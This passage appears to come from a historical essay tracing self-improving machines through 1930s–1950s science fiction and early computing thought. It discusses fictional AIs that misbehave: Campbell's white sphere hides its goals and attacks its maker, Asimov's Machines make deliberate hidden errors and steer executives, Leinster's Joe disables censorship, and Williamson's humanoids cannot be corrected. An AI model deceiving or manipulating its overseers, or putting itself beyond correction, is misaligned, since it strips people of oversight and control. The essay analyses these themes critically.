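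While the two men wait under it, Roal imagines a machine of the far future made of "pure, living force" instead of metal. F-2 goes outside to build such a machine. It first needs a power plant nearly five hundred feet high, and it succeeds on the second attempt.

| New machine | Built by | Time taken | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | nearly all the machines together | a day | combines all scientific knowledge |
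| F-2 | F-1, from Roal's idea about hydrogen | not stated, apparently very short | destroys matter for energy; unlimited memory |
| C-R-U-1 | F-2 | not stated, apparently very short | directs other machines |
| Power plant | F-2 | many hours, until long after sunset | supplies the forces for the last step |
| White sphere | F-2, with the plant | half an hour | exists without matter; attacks F-2 |
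| Golden sphere | F-2, with the plant | the rest of the night | grows by itself; drives off the Outsiders |

The golden sphere catches the invaders on their way to Mars. It turns their flagship inside out without damaging it, restores it, permanently freezes everything aboard, and tells the other invaders to go home. F-2, the narrator, says 125,000 years have since passed. Millions of beings of force now live on the planets, and F-2, the last of the metal machines, is about to die.

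### Is it the first singularity story?

Much of the text supports readers who call "The Last Evolution" the first story of a technological singularity. Vernor Vinge later used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Campbell's machines go from F-1 to the golden sphere in a few days, and each major step changes what the next designer can do. F-1 needs tentacles and wrecks itself building one machine, while F-2 assembles its machines out of pure forces and keeps working. At the end, the makers no longer understand what they have made. When F-2 tries to examine the white sphere's mind, the sphere brushes its thoughts aside.

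The claim that "The Last Evolution" came first is hard to defend, though. Machines design their offspring in Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), and one of the Sirian brains in "The Metal Horde" designs its own superior. "The Last Evolution" has a longer chain of machines designing their successors, and a much shorter timescale, than either story. A more careful claim would be that it was the first to combine the two.

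Roal is a more serious problem for the claim. The two biggest advances, the destruction of matter and the being of pure force, both begin as human guesses, and F-2 tells him that human brains have "leapt ahead of us". The machines do the checking and building, at great speed. Good's argument needs a machine that surpasses us in every intellectual activity, and F-1 and F-2 do not, since neither can make Roal's kind of guess. Taylor and Dorin, in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, find the story more optimistic than "Automata" because human creativity and machine logic complement each other. But if the machines need Roal, they can progress no faster than he has ideas, and no redesign of the machines has removed that limit.

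The machines' history before the invasion fits this reading. They have been able to think and act independently since 2500 at the latest, and Roal says they are already far more intelligent than people. If that intelligence were enough to start a runaway process, the process should have started decades before 2538. Instead the machines live contentedly and do what people need. They build F-1 only when the Outsiders threaten their creators.

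The times in the table do not shrink steadily either. F-1 takes a day and F-2 apparently far less, but the power plant then takes many hours because it is enormous. Campbell's machines progress rapidly, but he never suggests that each design must come faster than the last.

The golden sphere is also meant to be the end of the series, the "last evolution" of the title. F-2 calls the beings of force "eternal, and omniscient", and an omniscient designer has nothing left to learn, so improvement stops because it is complete. However, the golden sphere says "I grow now" and doubles in size without help from any maker, the only time in the story that a machine of the main series enlarges itself. Campbell doesn't say whether it also becomes more intelligent. By the end the beings of force number millions, but F-2 reports no better kind among them.

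In "The Last Evolution" the Outsiders kill humanity, and the machines lose most of a fleet trying to prevent it. In many later stories a superior machine kills humanity or lets it die. Roal does not regret humanity's end. He calls man a parasite that lived first on plants and then on machines, and concludes that nature has economically removed him now that his work is done. He thinks chemical life could begin by accident but a machine able to copy itself could not, so life had to come first to build it. This is close to Paley's point that a watch able to make watches would still need a maker, except that Roal's makers arose by chance.

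### The white sphere

Campbell describes F-2's failed attempt in a few paragraphs. The power plant works for half an hour in a violent storm and leaves a white globe, about a foot across, floating in the air. F-2 probes the globe but learns nothing. It has the plant act on the globe again, in a way Campbell doesn't specify, and repeats the probe. This time the globe answers that things of matter are inefficient and that it can exist quite alone. It then fires at F-2, who has already moved. The plant hits the globe with a much stronger beam until it shrinks and disappears. When the golden sphere appears at sunrise, it tells F-2 that the earlier attempt "came near destroying all things".

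AI researchers would now recognise the problem of a designer that builds a machine more capable than itself, cannot inspect its goals, and discovers them only when the machine attacks. Nothing here shows that any researcher took the problem from Campbell, and the likeness is broad. But the scene is more specific than a general fear of rebellious machines. F-2 is itself a machine, well disposed towards people and far better informed than they are, yet it cannot tell in advance what goals its successor will have or ensure that they are good.

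The white sphere regards F-2 as inefficient, just as F-2 had regarded its maker, F-1, when it broke F-1 up for atoms. The sphere is not greedy or cruel either. Campbell presents the earlier incident as sensible and the later one as a near catastrophe, and the main difference is that F-1 had already collapsed while F-2 could fight back. The metal machines in this story don't share the Sirian brains' dread of a superior. F-1 and F-2 build their replacements without hesitation, and F-2 goes to its death describing its own kind as poor and inefficient. This willingness to be replaced lets the series continue, but it also leaves F-2 exposed when a successor turns out badly.

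Campbell had already imagined a remedy in a 1930 story, in which Sirian scientists study the human brain, find what produces loyalty, and build it into a machine from the start. He says nothing comparable about the golden sphere. C-R-U-1 floats beside F-2 during the second attempt, but Campbell doesn't say that it helps, or that F-2 changes the design. The new sphere just happens to be gentle. F-2 survives the white sphere because the plant that made it is still strong enough to destroy it. The golden sphere doubles in size within moments of its creation, and F-2 never finds out whether the plant could have destroyed it too.

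## Campbell's "Twilight" and "The Machine", 1934–1935

In five stories of 1934 and 1935, Campbell took up what machines would want once they had outgrown their makers, and what becomes of people who have machines to do everything for them. "The Last Evolution" says little about either subject. Campbell signed all five stories Don A. Stuart, in which "Don A." spells his wife's name, Dona.

Campbell kept his own name for space adventures and published under both names at the same time. Margins' *Astounding Stories, February 1935* lists "The Machine" as by Stuart, in the same issue as an instalment of Campbell's serial "The Mightiest Machine". Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* describes Campbell as a leading writer of "super science" who later pioneered a more sophisticated kind of fiction. The change is clear in the first Stuart story, which has no fighting and whose hero remembers the future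 mostly through its sad songs.

### Machines that nobody can stop

In Campbell's "Twilight" (1934), the narrator retells a story told by Jim Bendell, a real estate man, who heard it from a hitch-hiker he picked up in December 1932. The hitch-hiker, Ares Sen Kenlin, was a scientist from the year 3059. An experiment had thrown him seven million years into the future, and on the way home he had overshot his own time by more than a thousand years.

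Kenlin had arrived outside a city in what was once Nevada. People had left it at least 150,000 years before, but machines still cleaned the streets, tended the rooftop gardens and served him a meal. A caretaker machine supplied and adjusted the others and repaired them when it could. When it couldn't, a truck took the broken machine back to the shop that had made it and left an identical one. In the terms used here, this is a self-reproducing society of machines, but it doesn't improve because each replacement is the same model. On Neptune, Kenlin visited a city where no human had touched a machine for more than three million years.

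People still lived in a few cities. They were small and gentle, with large heads and minds far better than Kenlin's. One did integrals in his head that Kenlin would normally have given to a machine, but only because Kenlin asked. They wondered about the machines and the stars but did nothing about it. They could live for 3,000 years, yet a city of 100,000 had only one birth a month. Twelve births a year would sustain at most 36,000 people, so the city was slowly emptying.

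Campbell offers several reasons for this loss of curiosity. The machines did all the work. The people no longer read or wrote, and their speech had changed so much that they could not understand their ancestors' sound recordings. Earlier generations had also exterminated almost every other living thing. They began with diseases and insects, and each extinction upset the balance of nature and forced them into the next. Kenlin also describes the human race as if it were one man, with a youth, a long prime and an old age. If races grow old in this way, people would have declined even without the machines. Campbell never chooses between these explanations, so anyone who reads "Twilight" as a warning against machines has to supply part of the argument.

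The people had once owned machines that could think, but someone had switched them off and nobody remembered how to start them. Before he left, Kenlin deciphered some old records, started five of these machines, connected them and gave them a problem that he thought might take a million years to solve. He told them to build "a curious machine", one with the quality that people had lost.

This order is odd by the standards of the earlier stories. The engineers in "The Metal Horde" wanted a machine that could solve harder equations, and F-2 in "The Last Evolution" wanted a successor strong enough to beat an invader. Kenlin asks for a machine with a motive. He has learned that intelligence is not much use by itself, since the little people have plenty of it and have stopped using it. He says the order "may help" but doesn't say whom, and he doesn't ask for a machine that cares about people.

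### Curiosity with nothing left to study

The October 1935 issue of Astounding Stories announced "Night" as the "long-awaited sequel" to "Twilight". In the story, a pilot, Bob Carter, tests what he believes is an antigravity coil. The coil distorts time instead and drops him on an Earth so old that the Sun is a dim red disc and the air lies on the ground as snow. He walks into a city full of machines that could once repair, power and copy themselves but stopped working billions of years ago.

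Campbell gives the failure an engineering explanation. Electrical machines need certain parts to resist the current by a certain amount. Some materials lose all their resistance at extremely low temperatures, so as the temperature fell, the circuits went out of balance. The machines stopped automatically and stayed off until they got new parts. The new parts were as faulty as the old ones, so the machines started and stopped for months until they stopped for good. Carter finds the repair machines halted at a break in the city, with new beams half attached.

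The machines in this episode could copy a design perfectly for billions of years, but they could not change it. A machine that could have redesigned one component might have kept the city running. Carter realises that machines built for a colder planet might still be running, and he uses the last of the city's stored energy to signal Neptune.

A ship comes for Carter, piloted by a glowing golden metal globe four feet across, similar to the golden sphere at the end of "The Last Evolution". The globe belongs to a society of curious machines. Campbell does not mention Kenlin or his five machines in "Night", but the curious machines seem to be what Kenlin ordered. They arrived when humanity was almost gone, and they let the last people die. The globe tells Carter that the machines didn't know how to save humanity at the time, and that in any case it was better for people to die out than to decline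 further. The second reason would have applied even if the machines had known how to save humanity, so the first can't have mattered much.

The machines treat Carter well, feeding him and sending him home. But nothing in their design requires them to want more humans, and their own wants have become a burden to them. They must investigate, and they have already investigated everything. One problem remains, which Campbell does not name. They don't want to solve it but have to keep trying. Carter concludes that whoever made them "gave them function and forgot purpose".

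The machines are also running out of hydrogen, their only usable fuel. Carter senses that they look forward to the end, and he wonders whether they were glad to feed him because his meals used up some of the supply.

In 1932 Campbell gave his beings of force eternal life and complete knowledge, and presented this as a triumph. By 1935 he had thought about how such a being would spend its time. The globe says it holds all the memories of the machines it replaced, but it doesn't claim to be cleverer than they were. In a universe with almost nothing left to learn, another round of improvement would bring hardly any benefit.

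### The task of making a better machine

"The Machine" appeared in February of the same year, eight months before "Night". It opens on Earth in the early twenty-second century. Since the 1950s, a machine from another world has supplied everyone's food, controlled the weather and run the government. Most people lounge about or play games. A few take up their ancestors' skills as hobbies, such as growing vegetables or reading old books. Tal Mason has built a 1940s propeller plane and refined its fuel, although the Machine forbids him to fly anything so dangerous and offers everyone safe automatic air cars. Then the air cars, food dispensers and screens stop, and the Machine announces that it is leaving and explains why.

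The history of the machine in "The Machine" goes back many thousands of years to a planet called Dwranl. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the people of Dwranl designed a thinking machine and gave it the task of making better versions of itself. In "The Last Evolution", by contrast, improvement is a means of winning a war.

That brings "The Machine" closer than Campbell's earlier stories to what researchers now mean by recursive self-improvement. Taylor and Dorin write of "better versions" in the plural, but they don't say how many there were or whether each came sooner than the last, so their account alone doesn't establish a runaway process. In any case, Campbell's plot begins after the improvement has succeeded and is about what the finished machine does.

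The Machine had a second instruction, to make life better for its makers, and it took over their work, economy and government. Over many generations they forgot how to look after themselves and began to worship it. The Machine decided its help was harming them and left so that they would have to relearn what they had lost. It then came to Earth, solved everyone's problems again, and watched people decline in the same way.

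This machine does not rebel or abandon the goal its makers gave it, but it is free to decide what that goal means, and this causes the trouble. It first takes a better life to mean food, warmth and safety, but by the time it leaves, it has settled on independence, judged by the fate of the race rather than of the people then living. In its farewell speech it says that the race will survive even though many individuals will die, and that the hobbyists know how to grow food. It has asked nobody's permission. Most people have no idea how to stay alive, and many of them turn to cannibalism.

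A reader can object that a machine this intelligent should have managed better. It had seen on Dwranl what happens when it does everything, yet it did the same on Earth. It could have taught people to farm or withdrawn over fifty years instead of in an afternoon. Campbell needs the sudden departure for his plot, but the story is a weak argument about superior minds because it depends on the Machine making the same mistake twice.

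The Machine's departure doesn't cure the decline. Mason leads a group north to a city that people had abandoned after the Machine came, and they repair old equipment, farm and fight off raiders. A few generations later their descendants drift south, where they can pick wild food off the trees. They lose the habit of work and start to worship the memory of the Machine as "Gaht". The Machine had blamed its own presence for the decline, but this relapse happens after it has gone, which suggests that any easy life would have had the same effect.

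The writer and editor Lester del Rey later recalled that readers of the time longed for machines that would make everything easy, so the story surprised them. It may well have surprised readers of *Astounding*, although Butler, Eliot and Forster had already described people who grow feeble in the care of machines, and Forster's "The Machine Stops" had even included worship of the machine. Campbell added a machine that notices the harm and leaves, which the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) refuse to do.

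Groff Conklin reprinted "The Machine", which had appeared in a magazine in 1935, in the 1946 anthology *Best of Science Fiction*. The anthology stayed available through many reissues, so researchers of the 1950s and 1960s could have come across the story there.

### Breeding in place of building

Campbell wrote two sequels in 1935 in which the human race, rather than a machine, improves. "The Invaders" takes place three thousand years after the Machine leaves, when people live idly in a world like a garden. Three-eyed aliens land, dissect a young woman named Meg while her lover Jan watches, and enslave everyone else. They then breed humans like cattle, using drugs to make people accept the partners chosen for them. Jan is strong but dull, so they pair him with Wan, one of the few clever women left. When he is too old to work or father children, they kill him.

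Campbell makes the aliens partly sympathetic. He gives one chapter to a report by their leader, who sees that humans were once great and thinks of his work as putting the scattered pieces back together. The breeding makes humans more intelligent. Over the following centuries, harsher officials take over and produce separate types for labour, guard duty and research. When one of the clever types begins to show independence, the head of the programme has every living member of that type killed.

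In "Rebellion", three thousand years after the landing, the aliens have bred humans to be so honest and obedient that they let one, Bar-73-R32, manage the eugenics department. He wants to breed people who can think for themselves, but he learns from the records that someone produced such people fifty years earlier and the aliens destroyed them. So he invents lying. No human has hidden anything from the aliens for thirty centuries, and they have stopped looking for it. He chooses and trains a successor more inventive than himself, who continues the programme. Within a few generations, it produces a small elite with perfect memories and psychic powers, who work out the Machine's antigravity in about three years, make themselves immune to the aliens' weapons, and exile the aliens to Venus.

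Bar-73-R32's programme is a self-improvement loop in which each director breeds cleverer humans, one of whom becomes the next director and does the job better. Stapledon's Great Brains also designed their successors, but over immense periods. Campbell's loop is faster, but each generation still has to grow up. A machine that designs machines has no such delay, or at least a much shorter one.

Whoever starts the loop also loses control of it. Bar-73-R32 accepts alien rule and wants only to breed humans with enough initiative to help the economy, but the people he breeds are independent enough to want the aliens gone. F-2 had the same difficulty with the white sphere.

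Both sequels are stories about eugenics, the attempt to improve human beings by controlling who has children, and in both it works. Campbell shows the cruelty of the aliens' methods, but those methods also rescue humanity from its decline, and the rebels win their freedom by continuing them in secret. The premise of both stories is that intelligence is mainly inherited, that comfort destroys it, and that a breeder can restore it. In "Night", the golden globe states the theory in general terms, saying that evolution is a rise under pressure and that a species sinks without it.

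"The Machine" does little to support that theory. The Machine rules Earth for about a century and a half, which is five or six generations and far too few for inherited intelligence to collapse. Most people cannot farm or make fuel because nobody has taught them. Mason and the other hobbyists, who learned from books, do well. The plot therefore suggests that schools would have helped, but Campbell turns to breeding in the sequels.

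Most of the Stuart stories discussed here share this idea that only the race counts, not the individual. The Machine lets people starve for the good of the race, and the curious machines let the whole species die out because they think it has sunk low enough. The aliens kill Jan when they have no further use for him.

Critics now often judge Campbell severely. HiLobrow, which reprinted his "The Last Evolution" in 2020, calls him visionary but also "racist and conservative". Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* calls him "an open fascist" and says this is well documented. These labels do not show what he believed in the 1930s, and a character's opinions are not always the author's. Still, "Twilight" directly shows some of the ideas he was willing to have a hero express.

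Kenlin ranks peoples by their music, from "savages" through "semisavages" and the "semicivilized" up to a "mature race". He praises black American music as the best of the twentieth century, but does so while describing the simple and beautiful music of the semisavages. Elsewhere he mourns the human race, specifying that he means all of it and not its white, yellow or black part. He also tells Bendell that his father, a geneticist, made him as an experiment, the first of a "new race", and that the rest of the world followed the example. Bendell notes that Kenlin is white and twice calls him magnificent.

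## Astounding and its engineers, 1937–1952

Campbell took over *Astounding* from F. Orlin Tremaine at the end of 1937, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Tremaine had published the Don A. Stuart stories of 1934 and 1935. Campbell wrote little fiction as editor, so he later influenced the idea of self-improving machines mostly through the work he bought from others. He bought stories about robots and computers, as well as factual articles on how real calculating machines worked.

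### Calculators in the science articles

In Campbell's "When the Atoms Failed" (1930), the inventor Waterson does not rule out that an improved version of MIT's calculator could think. *Tools for Brains* (Vernon, 1939), an article Campbell printed about MIT's machines, rejects this possibility in its opening paragraph. Vernon points out that a calculator given 3 and 5 does not know that they make 8. It starts at 3, adds 1 five times and stops.

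Vernon still admired the machines. Solving the wave equation for a fairly simple atom could take six weeks on an electric desk calculator. Three operators could do it in an hour or less on MIT's differential analyzer, after spending up to several days setting it up. MIT was building a better analyzer that would read its settings from a tape, check them, and flash a light beside any part that was still wrong. But it would not detect an answer that made no physical sense, and the blurb under the article's title laments that a machine can't say "That's plain cockeyed!"

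Vernon twice comes close to describing machines that help to improve machines. He wanted a future calculator to store the equivalent of many volumes of mathematical tables, some of which it would have to compute itself because nobody had done so accurately enough. He also expected the new calculators to lead to better vacuum tubes and perhaps to "new types of computing machines based on different principles". MIT's new analyzer would contain hundreds of vacuum tubes, so better tubes could mean better analyzers, which could help engineers design better tubes. Vernon did not take this idea further. In his account, people choose every problem and draw up every design, and the machine does arithmetic for them.

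Campbell returned to computing after the war. The Past Presented lists four articles on the subject from 1949. E. L. Locke explained digital and analogue calculators in January and reviewed Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in September. In February J. J. Coupling described the Selectron, a new tube for storing data. "Coupling" was the pen name of John R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who took it from a term in atomic physics. The fourth, "Electrical Mathematicians", appeared in May under the name Lorne Maclaughlan, which may also have been a pseudonym.

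Maclaughlan's figures show how fast people were improving computers without help from a self-improving machine. The relay computers of the war years were twelve times faster than the punched-card machine at Harvard, and ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was over a thousand times faster than the relay computers. ENIAC handled one problem involving 200,000 digits in four minutes, while a person would need twenty hours just to write the digits down. A single Selectron was supposed to store about 1,200 digits, six times as many as ENIAC's entire fast memory. Maclaughlan added that designers were progressing so quickly that their machines were obsolete before they were finished.

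By 1949 one of Vernon's reasons for denying that machines think had weakened. He had argued that a punched-card machine goes "blindly, unthinkingly, ahead" even when its own results call for a change of procedure. ENIAC could choose between sequences of operations as a calculation progressed, and Maclaughlan wrote that it would almost seem to have "a kind of built-in judgment". He did not want it to have more. He listed emotion and creative ability among the human qualities that a mathematical machine is better without, and asked for a tireless slave that would never surprise its owners. Whoever introduced his article, presumably Campbell, looked forward to what Maclaughlan wanted to avoid, calling the machines brains that so far "think only on low levels" and promising that they "will be planners yet".

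General magazines described the same machines in more excited language. In the *Saturday Evening Post* article *You're Not Very Smart After All*, Kobler (1950) wrote of "wonder-working robots" whose power for good or evil exceeded that of nuclear fission, though he conceded that they "merely count and measure". *Astounding* instead gave its readers a circuit diagram and an explanation of binary arithmetic. This material did not explain how a machine might design a better one, but it gave readers enough knowledge to judge whether a story about computers was plausible.

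### How many readers were engineers

Campbell often said that his readers were scientists and engineers, and he surveyed them to prove it. *Science-Fiction Fans in Socio-Economic Perspective* (Berger, 1977) compared the results with later polls. In 1949 only 6.7 per cent of *Astounding*'s readers were women, compared with 38.2 per cent of readers in the publisher's 1937 survey of all kinds of pulps. *Astounding*'s readers had a median income of $4,800, nearly double the national figure of $2,480, and more than half had some higher education.

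The figures on what readers had studied come from a 1958 survey, several years after this period. It found that 66.1 per cent had majored in the physical or biological sciences, and 29.5 per cent had studied engineering. These percentages probably cover only readers who went to college, because the sciences, social sciences and liberal arts together add up to almost 100. If just over half the readers had been to college and two thirds of those had studied science, then about a third of all readers had scientific training, which is still a high proportion for a 25-cent newsstand magazine.

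Campbell had a commercial reason to want a high number, since he was trying to attract advertisers of scientific goods. Readers described their subjects and occupations in their own words, and Campbell sorted the answers under his own headings. Black Gate's *A Man of Science* describes a later booklet, produced by the magazine for advertisers, that called the typical *Analog* reader "Mr. Science" and claimed that 38.4 per cent of such readers had done graduate study, compared with 2.3 per cent for "Mr. Average".

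Judging by the surveys, some of the people who built computers after the war probably read *Astounding*, but the surveys don't show which ones. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the magazine's dominance ended abruptly when *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* appeared in 1949 and *Galaxy* in 1950. An engineer who remembered reading science fiction in the 1950s may therefore have been reading Campbell's competitors.

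### Robots with fixed abilities

Isaac Asimov, a chemist who began selling stories to Campbell as a student, stated his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. *Feminine Intuition* (Asimov, 1969) still opens with the three laws.

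Asimov credited Campbell with first putting the Three Laws of Robotics into words, in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell replied that he had only picked them out of stories Asimov had already written. Both men remembered the conversation yet disagreed about whose idea the laws were, which is a reason for caution about claims of influence that rest on much weaker evidence.

"Runaround" treats the laws as forces of different strengths. On Mercury, two engineers send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The Third Law drives Speedy back from danger near the selenium pool, while the Second Law drives it forward to obey the order. The Second Law is normally stronger, but one of the engineers gave the order casually, and the makers had strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot was expensive. The two forces balance at a certain distance from the pool,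 and Speedy runs in circles there. One engineer finally walks into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law, which is stronger than the other two, makes Speedy rescue him.

In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), the robot Speedy does not become more intelligent, and its laws do not change. The Three Laws also don't cover the design of robots. A robot that obeyed them could design a more capable robot, and would have to give it the same laws only if it concluded that omitting them might let a human come to harm. Asimov did not need to resolve this in 1942 because people designed all of his robots.

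In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a machine does more than its makers intended. "Logics" are home terminals with screens and keyboards, linked to central "tanks" that store most of the world's information. A tiny accident on the assembly line gives one of them, Joe, a will of its own. Joe wants to be useful, so it turns off the system's censorship and makes every logic answer any question, including how to commit an undetectable murder. Nobody can switch off the tanks because civilisation depends on them. A repairman solves the problem by finding Joe and disconnecting it.

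Joe gets its ability from an accidental difference in manufacture, as Alfred Marshall had imagined in the 1860s, but it leaves no descendants to inherit the difference. It can also combine facts in the tanks into discoveries that no human has made. It could presumably tell an engineer how to build a better logic, but this never happens in the story. Leinster's narrator remarks that Joe is unlike the ambitious robots people read about, which decide that the human race is inefficient and replace it.

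In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), black humanoid machines arrive in an American town to serve people and guard them from harm. They count sharp tools, dangerous hobbies and unhappiness as harm, and they operate on the brains of anyone who resists. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the story in its timeline as an early treatment of how hard it is to write down everything people value. It calls the result a "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for what happens when a machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate.

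Williamson's humanoids spread from planet to planet, all directed by a central machine on their home world. Their inventor, Sledge, built the machine after a terrible war and protected it so well that nobody, including him, can change its directive. Since he cannot correct it, he spends the story trying to destroy it. In Campbell's "The Last Evolution", F-2 nearly dies because its successor differs from it in a way it did not foresee. Sledge has the opposite problem, because he made his machine too hard to change. Williamson makes the machine frightening without having it improve itself.

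### Ten steps in "The Evitable Conflict"

In June 1950 *Astounding* published Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which four great computers called the Machines run the world economy. The story then became the last chapter of Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors that should be impossible, such as 20,000 tons of surplus steel and a canal two months behind schedule. He asks Vincent Silver, Director of Research at the manufacturer U. S. Robots, to have the Machines checked and learns that no human can do it.

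The Director's reason is the way the Machines were designed. A team of mathematicians works for several years to calculate an artificial brain that can do certain similar calculations. They use it to calculate a second, more complicated brain, then use the second to calculate a third. The Machines are the result of ten such steps.

In Asimov's text, mathematicians create every brain and use each one to calculate the next, much as the Sirian engineers in Campbell's "The Metal Horde" used their calculating machines to design a better one. TV Tropes summarises this as something stronger, a series of ten generations in which each brain creates the next, starting from the best one that people could design. That summary omits the mathematicians' part in the later steps.

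Even so, the passage describes a real loop that runs through people and machines together. Designing one of these brains requires an enormous calculation, which the previous brain is good at. In the formula E = a + (b × c), both *b* and *c* are above zero, because a better design yields a better calculator and a better calculator makes the next design possible. Leinster's and Williamson's stories contain no such loop.

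Asimov gives no reason to call this process an intelligence explosion, though. He says that the first brain took several years but not how long the others took, so the steps could have been getting shorter, longer or neither. He doesn't explain why there were ten, and nobody in the story proposes an eleventh. The process is over before the story begins, and Asimov describes it in three sentences. *AI Risk & Opportunity* cites "The Evitable Conflict" only in a cross-reference under Williamson's story, about what machines value, and not among the forerunners of the intelligence explosion, although those three sentences could have justified listing it there too.

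The Machines are also narrower than the ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good described in 1965. Byerley says they are too fast and complicated in their own field for people to control in detail, but they are not super-brains. One of his deputies, Mackenzie, gives the example of cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They can't explain how they do it, so they can't supply the data a Machine would need to replace them. Mackenzie concludes that people must still discover new data and devise new concepts. Roal had a similar role in "The Last Evolution", supplying guesses that the machines could only check.

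Susan Calvin, the company's expert on robot minds, thinks that Mackenzie underestimates the Machines. She believes that they have extended the First Law from single human beings to humanity, and that the errors are deliberate. The errors hurt members of a society that opposes the Machines, and the Machines are quietly moving these people out of positions of influence. Disobedience doesn't help, because a Machine learns how far each executive departs from its advice and adjusts its advice to compensate. For example, if a manager always made 10 per cent more steel than the Machine recommended, it could recommend about 91 tons to get 100.

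Calvin thinks this may be wonderful, but admits she is guessing. When Byerley asked a Machine to explain the errors, it answered that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin trusts the Machines because she assumes the First Law survived ten redesigns that no human can check, and neither she nor Byerley asks whether it did. F-2 could not read the white sphere's mind either, but it learned within moments that the sphere was hostile, whereas nobody in Asimov's story has any way to find out if Calvin is wrong about the Machines.

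Asimov left no statement that he took the ten steps from anyone, though he had plenty of opportunity. By 1950 he had worked with Campbell, who wrote "The Metal Horde", for over a decade, and his first story in *Astounding*, "Trends", appeared in July 1939, in the same issue as Vernon's article. But anyone who knew that designing a calculator takes a lot of calculation could have thought of the idea unaided. Asimov's influence on researchers is better documented than his sources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to use the name of Calvin's profession, "robopsychology", as the title of a book containing material cut from his novel *The Turing Option*.

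### Wiener, Shannon and dianetics

Nevala-Lee (2018), a biographer of Campbell, writes that Campbell knew Norbert Wiener when Campbell was an undergraduate at MIT. Their documented contact came about twenty years later and concerned a form of psychotherapy.

At the end of May 1949 L. Ron Hubbard, one of Campbell's regular writers, moved to New Jersey to develop a treatment in which patients relived painful memories, supposedly including some from before birth. Campbell became a patient, then a collaborator and persistent promoter who claimed that the treatment could cure cancer. After two medical journals rejected a paper on it, *Astounding* ran Hubbard's "Dianetics" as its feature article in May 1950 (Menadue, 2018), one month before "The Evitable Conflict". Hubbard later built many of the same ideas into Scientology.

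The published theory of dianetics often compares the mind to a computer. A patient free of harmful memories is a "clear", by analogy with clearing an adding machine, and a "demon circuit" is a memory that drains the mind's resources. Nevala-Lee argues that most of this came from Campbell. Hubbard's letters from before the collaboration don't make this comparison, and in a piece he wrote during it, he called Wiener "Dr. Werner". Campbell, however, attended a lecture by Wiener's collaborator Warren McCulloch and then wrote to the novelist Robert Heinlein that the brain is a computer of the same type as ENIAC. Nevala-Lee concludes that Wiener's cybernetics was mainly branding for dianetics.

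In 1950 Yvette Gittleson reviewed Wiener's new popular book in *American Scientist* and remarked that Hubbard "had cybernetics, and got it wrong". Campbell nevertheless wrote to Wiener, who was by then warning the public about automatic machines, that further study of dianetics would "be of immense aid in your projects".

This letter is evidence of little beyond Campbell's hopes. He sent it to Wiener a year or more after Wiener published *Cybernetics*, so it cannot have influenced that book. The passages Nevala-Lee quotes are also not about machines that design machines. He documents influence in the other direction, from computing research to Campbell's editorials and Hubbard's book. Campbell even used the computer as a model for a mind that needs repair, and a "clear" is a mind restored to proper working order rather than redesigned.

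Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, was Campbell's neighbour, and Campbell told him about dianetics too. Shannon then wrote to McCulloch and encouraged him to meet Hubbard. Shannon, who said in the letter that he read science fiction "avidly", thought Hubbard would be worth meeting whether or not the treatment had any value. McCulloch wrote to Hubbard but was travelling and could not arrange a meeting.

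Shannon, one of the most important theorists of the computer age, was by his own account a keen reader of science fiction, and he knew the field well enough to rank Hubbard among its best writers. His letter documents that reading, which makes it better evidence than a magazine's survey of anonymous engineers. Pierce, who worked at the same laboratories, also wrote for *Astounding*. But Shannon was recommending a person, and the passages that Nevala-Lee quotes from the letter don't name any story or credit an idea to one.

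## Turing, von Neumann, Wiener and Good, 1948–1970

Between 1948 and 1970, the mathematicians John von Neumann, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about machines that might surpass their makers. Much of this writing was in lectures, essays and a book review, where they could speculate more freely than in technical papers. Turing, Wiener and Good also mentioned fiction, though for different purposes, and only Good described a loop in which machines get better at designing machines.

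### Von Neumann's threshold

In a 1948 lecture quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, von Neumann, who helped to shape the design of the electronic computer, said that automata above a certain minimum level of complication can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". Below that level, each generation of machines is simpler than the last, until one can build nothing. This decline might be expected at every level, because a factory normally needs both a full set of instructions for its product and the machinery to carry them out, which makes it more complicated than anything it produces.

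Von Neumann imagined a machine that could reproduce itself from a large store of spare parts. One component, the constructor, can build anything that a tape describes. If the tape describes the machine itself, the constructor builds a second machine, but the second machine has no tape, so it cannot build a third. Putting a description of the tape on the tape does not help, because that description would need describing too, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this by using the tape twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and then a copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The machine puts the duplicate into its offspring, which can then reproduce too.

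The same arrangement lets a simple machine have a more complicated child. Suppose the tape describes the machine plus a loom. The parent has no loom, but the child has one, along with the tape, so it can pass the loom on. This answers Wilford Hall's objection of 1891, at least as a matter of logic. But the loom's design still has to come from a person or from an accidental change in the tape that happens to be useful, and having a loom doesn't make a machine any better at writing tapes.

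In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann went further, saying that above the critical size the process could become explosive "if properly arranged", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities". *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes this as very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It was, but von Neumann did not say what the proper arrangement would be, and an automaton can be more complex than its parent without being a better designer.

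Von Neumann's lectures started from living things, which reproduce without getting simpler, and from Turing's proof that one machine can do the work of any other if it has a description of that machine. The worker machines in Campbell's 1930 story "The Metal Horde" also copied themselves, but nothing in the lectures suggests that von Neumann drew on that story or any other.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

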